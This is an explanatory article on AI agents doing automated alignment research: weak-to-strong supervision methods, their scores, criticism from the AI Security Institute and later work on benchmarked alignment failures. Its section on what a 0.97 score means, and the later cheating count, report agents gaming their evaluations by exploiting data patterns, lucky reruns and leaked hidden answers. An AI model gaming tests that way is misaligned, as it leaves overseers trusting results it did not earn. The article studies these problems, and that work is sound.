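The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many parameters. The team chose this pair because the gap between the two models was large, the supervisor did better than chance, and each finetuning run took less than two hours. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. This resembles reward modelling, where OpenAI's students had rarely recovered more than 20% of the gap. Half of the test data came from the same two datasets as the training data, and half from two other benchmarks.

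Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods:

- naive finetuning on the weak labels
- finetuning on only the most confident weak labels
- unsupervised elicitation, which uses no labels
- training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one judge

The best of these baselines reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents started with the baselines' code. Each worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and shared findings and code with the others. They had no access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. They reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours that cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

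The comparison with the human researchers is uneven. If the two authors worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' time. They also tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The experiment shows that a large automated search is affordable and can beat a short human effort. It doesn't show that an agent has better ideas than a researcher given the same time.

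The agents did best with a little guidance. Clark (2026) explains in *Import AI 454* that a person gave each agent a short, vague direction, such as combining weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, especially self-training, and their best PGR was almost three times the human baseline. A fixed workflow also hurt their results, because it kept them from running a small test of an idea before committing to a full experiment.

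People chose the problem, proposed directions, built the tests and checked whether the agents had achieved their scores legitimately. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, understates the human role when he calls proposing directions "the only meaningful role a human played in this research".

### Estimating when the supervisor is wrong

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, but not the one that reached 0.97. One method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong:

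1. The untrained student compares each pair of replies several times, with different prompts and with the replies in both orders. Its average preference serves as a first guess at which reply is better, and the variation shows how stable that guess is.
2. The method then models the supervisor's mistakes. The estimated error rate for each pair depends on how confident the supervisor was, how strong and stable the student's preference was, and whether the two agreed. No correct labels are necessary, because the method looks for the error rates that best explain the labels the supervisor gave.
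3. It combines the student's guess with the supervisor's label to get a new probability that each reply is the better one.
4. The student trains on these probabilities. Its new predictions replace the first guess, and the method estimates the supervisor's errors again. It does this twice.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. If w is the supervisor's label, and A and B mean that reply A or reply B is really better, then

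P(A | w) = P(w | A)P(A) / [P(w | A)P(A) + P(w | B)P(B)]

Suppose the student gives A an 80% probability of being better, but the supervisor chose B. On pairs like this one, the supervisor is estimated to choose B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The updated probability that A is better is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or 73%, so A remains the more likely answer. With a more reliable supervisor, at 90% and 10%, the probability would be 31%.

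OpenAI's confidence loss gives the supervisor's labels the same weight on every question, while this method gives them more weight where they seem reliable. But the method has to estimate reliability partly from the student's predictions. If both models favor long replies regardless of quality, their agreement will make the labels that favor long replies look reliable.

### Rewarding consistent answers

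A method with a PGR of 0.93 makes use of contrast-consistent search, the label-free technique that Burns had helped to develop in 2022. It works as follows:

1. The method looks in the student's activations for a direction that gives consistent judgements when the two replies swap places. The search can't tell which end of this direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels.
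2. It builds a new training set, drawing mostly on examples where this direction and the weak label agree.
3. The student makes one pass through that set.
4. The method makes small random changes to the student's parameters and moves them in whichever direction makes its answers more confident and consistent on 200 unlabelled training examples.
5. It repeats all this with 16 random seeds and averages the students' predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

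In the fourth step, each example gets the score

(1 − |p + p′ − 1|) × |2p − 1|

where p is the student's probability that reply A is better, and p′ is its probability that reply B is better when the replies appear in the opposite order. A student that gives 90% and 10% scores 0.8. One that always gives 90% to whichever reply comes first scores only 0.16, and one that always gives 50% scores zero.

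Farquhar and colleagues showed for the original technique that answers can be consistent but false. The weak labels reduce this risk by steering the student before the fourth step begins, but they would not help if the supervisor shared the student's bias.

A third method, which had a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fit the student's internal representation. One of its four criteria is whether similar examples have the same label. EleutherAI filtered out labels with a similar test in 2024, with generally poor results. The agents' version removed far more examples and combined several criteria, but the models and tasks also differed, so it is unclear why it did better.

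### Other tasks and a larger model

Wen and colleagues next tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It relied on the untrained student's own answers, which were much less accurate for code.

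Wen and colleagues also tried using the method that estimates the supervisor's errors to train Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training infrastructure and a different set of chat comparisons. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The base model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked the model to choose A or B immediately, and they think letting it reason first might have worked better.

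The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results "vanished in production". Anthropic's own summary also gives the impression that the best method failed, because it calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective. According to the technical report, the trial used the method with a PGR of 0.78, so it provides no direct evidence about whether the 0.97 method works on a production model. It does show how a method can depend on something that was true of one model and dataset, in this case that the student's predictions were already useful before training.

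### What a score of 0.97 means

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some used accidental patterns in the data, some took advantage of random variation between runs, and some got information about the hidden answers. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these exploits, and when the team changed the environment to prevent them, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says it disqualified the entries it caught. The team used chat preferences for the main search because that task was the hardest to exploit.

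Picking the best of many results can inflate a score even when nobody cheats. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and repeated runs of one method average 70% with a standard deviation of one point. The method's average PGR is 0.50, but the best of 100 runs will typically have a PGR of about 0.63. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. But an effect of this size would not explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, and the score of 0.94 on mathematics is good evidence that the best method's result on the chat test was not just luck.

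The high score suggests that the low PGRs of earlier methods were avoidable. For these two models, the weak labels and the student's existing knowledge together contained nearly enough information to match training on correct labels, which is encouraging for reward modelling.

The students did not train on correct labels, but the agents decided which methods to pursue using scores calculated from correct labels. An overseer of a superhuman model would have to trust a method chosen on tasks with known answers. This is dangerous because a method can fail on new tasks, as the agents' second method did. Its results on chat and mathematics gave good reason to trust it on code, but it did harm there, which was discovered only by checking against the correct answers.

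The experiment also differs from the future problem in other ways, including imitation saliency. Anthropic released the code, datasets and baselines, but no outside group appears to have published a full reproduction of the result.

### Criticism from the AI Security Institute

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at AISI, uses PGR as an example of a measure that people designed and agents then optimised. It warns that agents will eventually design such measures themselves. A flaw in one of these measures could then affect all the research that relied on it.

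More broadly, the paper warns that automated research could make an unsafe system look safe even if no agent intends to mislead anyone. Training agents to produce research that reviewers approve of will tend to leave the mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes. If ten studies each have a 20% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million, but it rises to 20% if they all depend on a single assumption that has a 20% chance of being false.

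In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike agrees that automated alignment research is hard to evaluate and says Anthropic made little progress on such tasks in 2025. But he argues that this need not prevent automation, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas, including weak-to-strong generalization. The disagreement is partly about how much of the work a measure like PGR covers. Agents can find methods that score well, but someone still has to judge, without an automatic score, whether a high score on Qwen models is evidence about how a method would work on a superhuman model.

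### Agents working on known alignment failures

In August 2026, Anthropic moved its agents to problems that already had public benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave the agents ten such problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and the invention of unsupported facts. They deliberately left out hard-to-supervise problems such as scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge. Citing the AISI paper, they argued that flawed human judgement could let an agent's errors on those problems go undetected, whereas on the ten they chose, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a method works.

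Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) word this more cautiously in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They say that benchmarks chosen in advance replace open-ended human judgement, and the title no longer includes "reliably". The weaker claim is more accurate, because people choose the benchmarks and language models grade some of the answers.

For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to find a way of training a model with two to seven billion parameters. The score on each benchmark was

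(trained model − untrained model) / (perfect score − untrained model)

Like the supervision gap recovered (SGR), this measure starts from the untrained model. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks together, and if any one of them did not improve, the overall score was zero. Using several benchmarks matters because optimizing a single one did not produce methods that generalized.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. Chen and colleagues found signs of cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly, agents had rerun the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

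The agents beat the best ideas of 28 safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers made proposals. The comparison was again uneven, because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The agents performed no differently when they started from the researchers' ideas.

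Anthropic's summary says the agents' fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but the test for this was weak. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five. These methods passed because the test had so few questions that it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. Its best dataset, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in an audit that used simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Unlike a weak supervisor, Sonnet 5 did not have to label questions it couldn't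 answer. It could also use the audit scores to choose between datasets. The two models were close in ability, at 156 and 158 on an index that combines many capability benchmarks.
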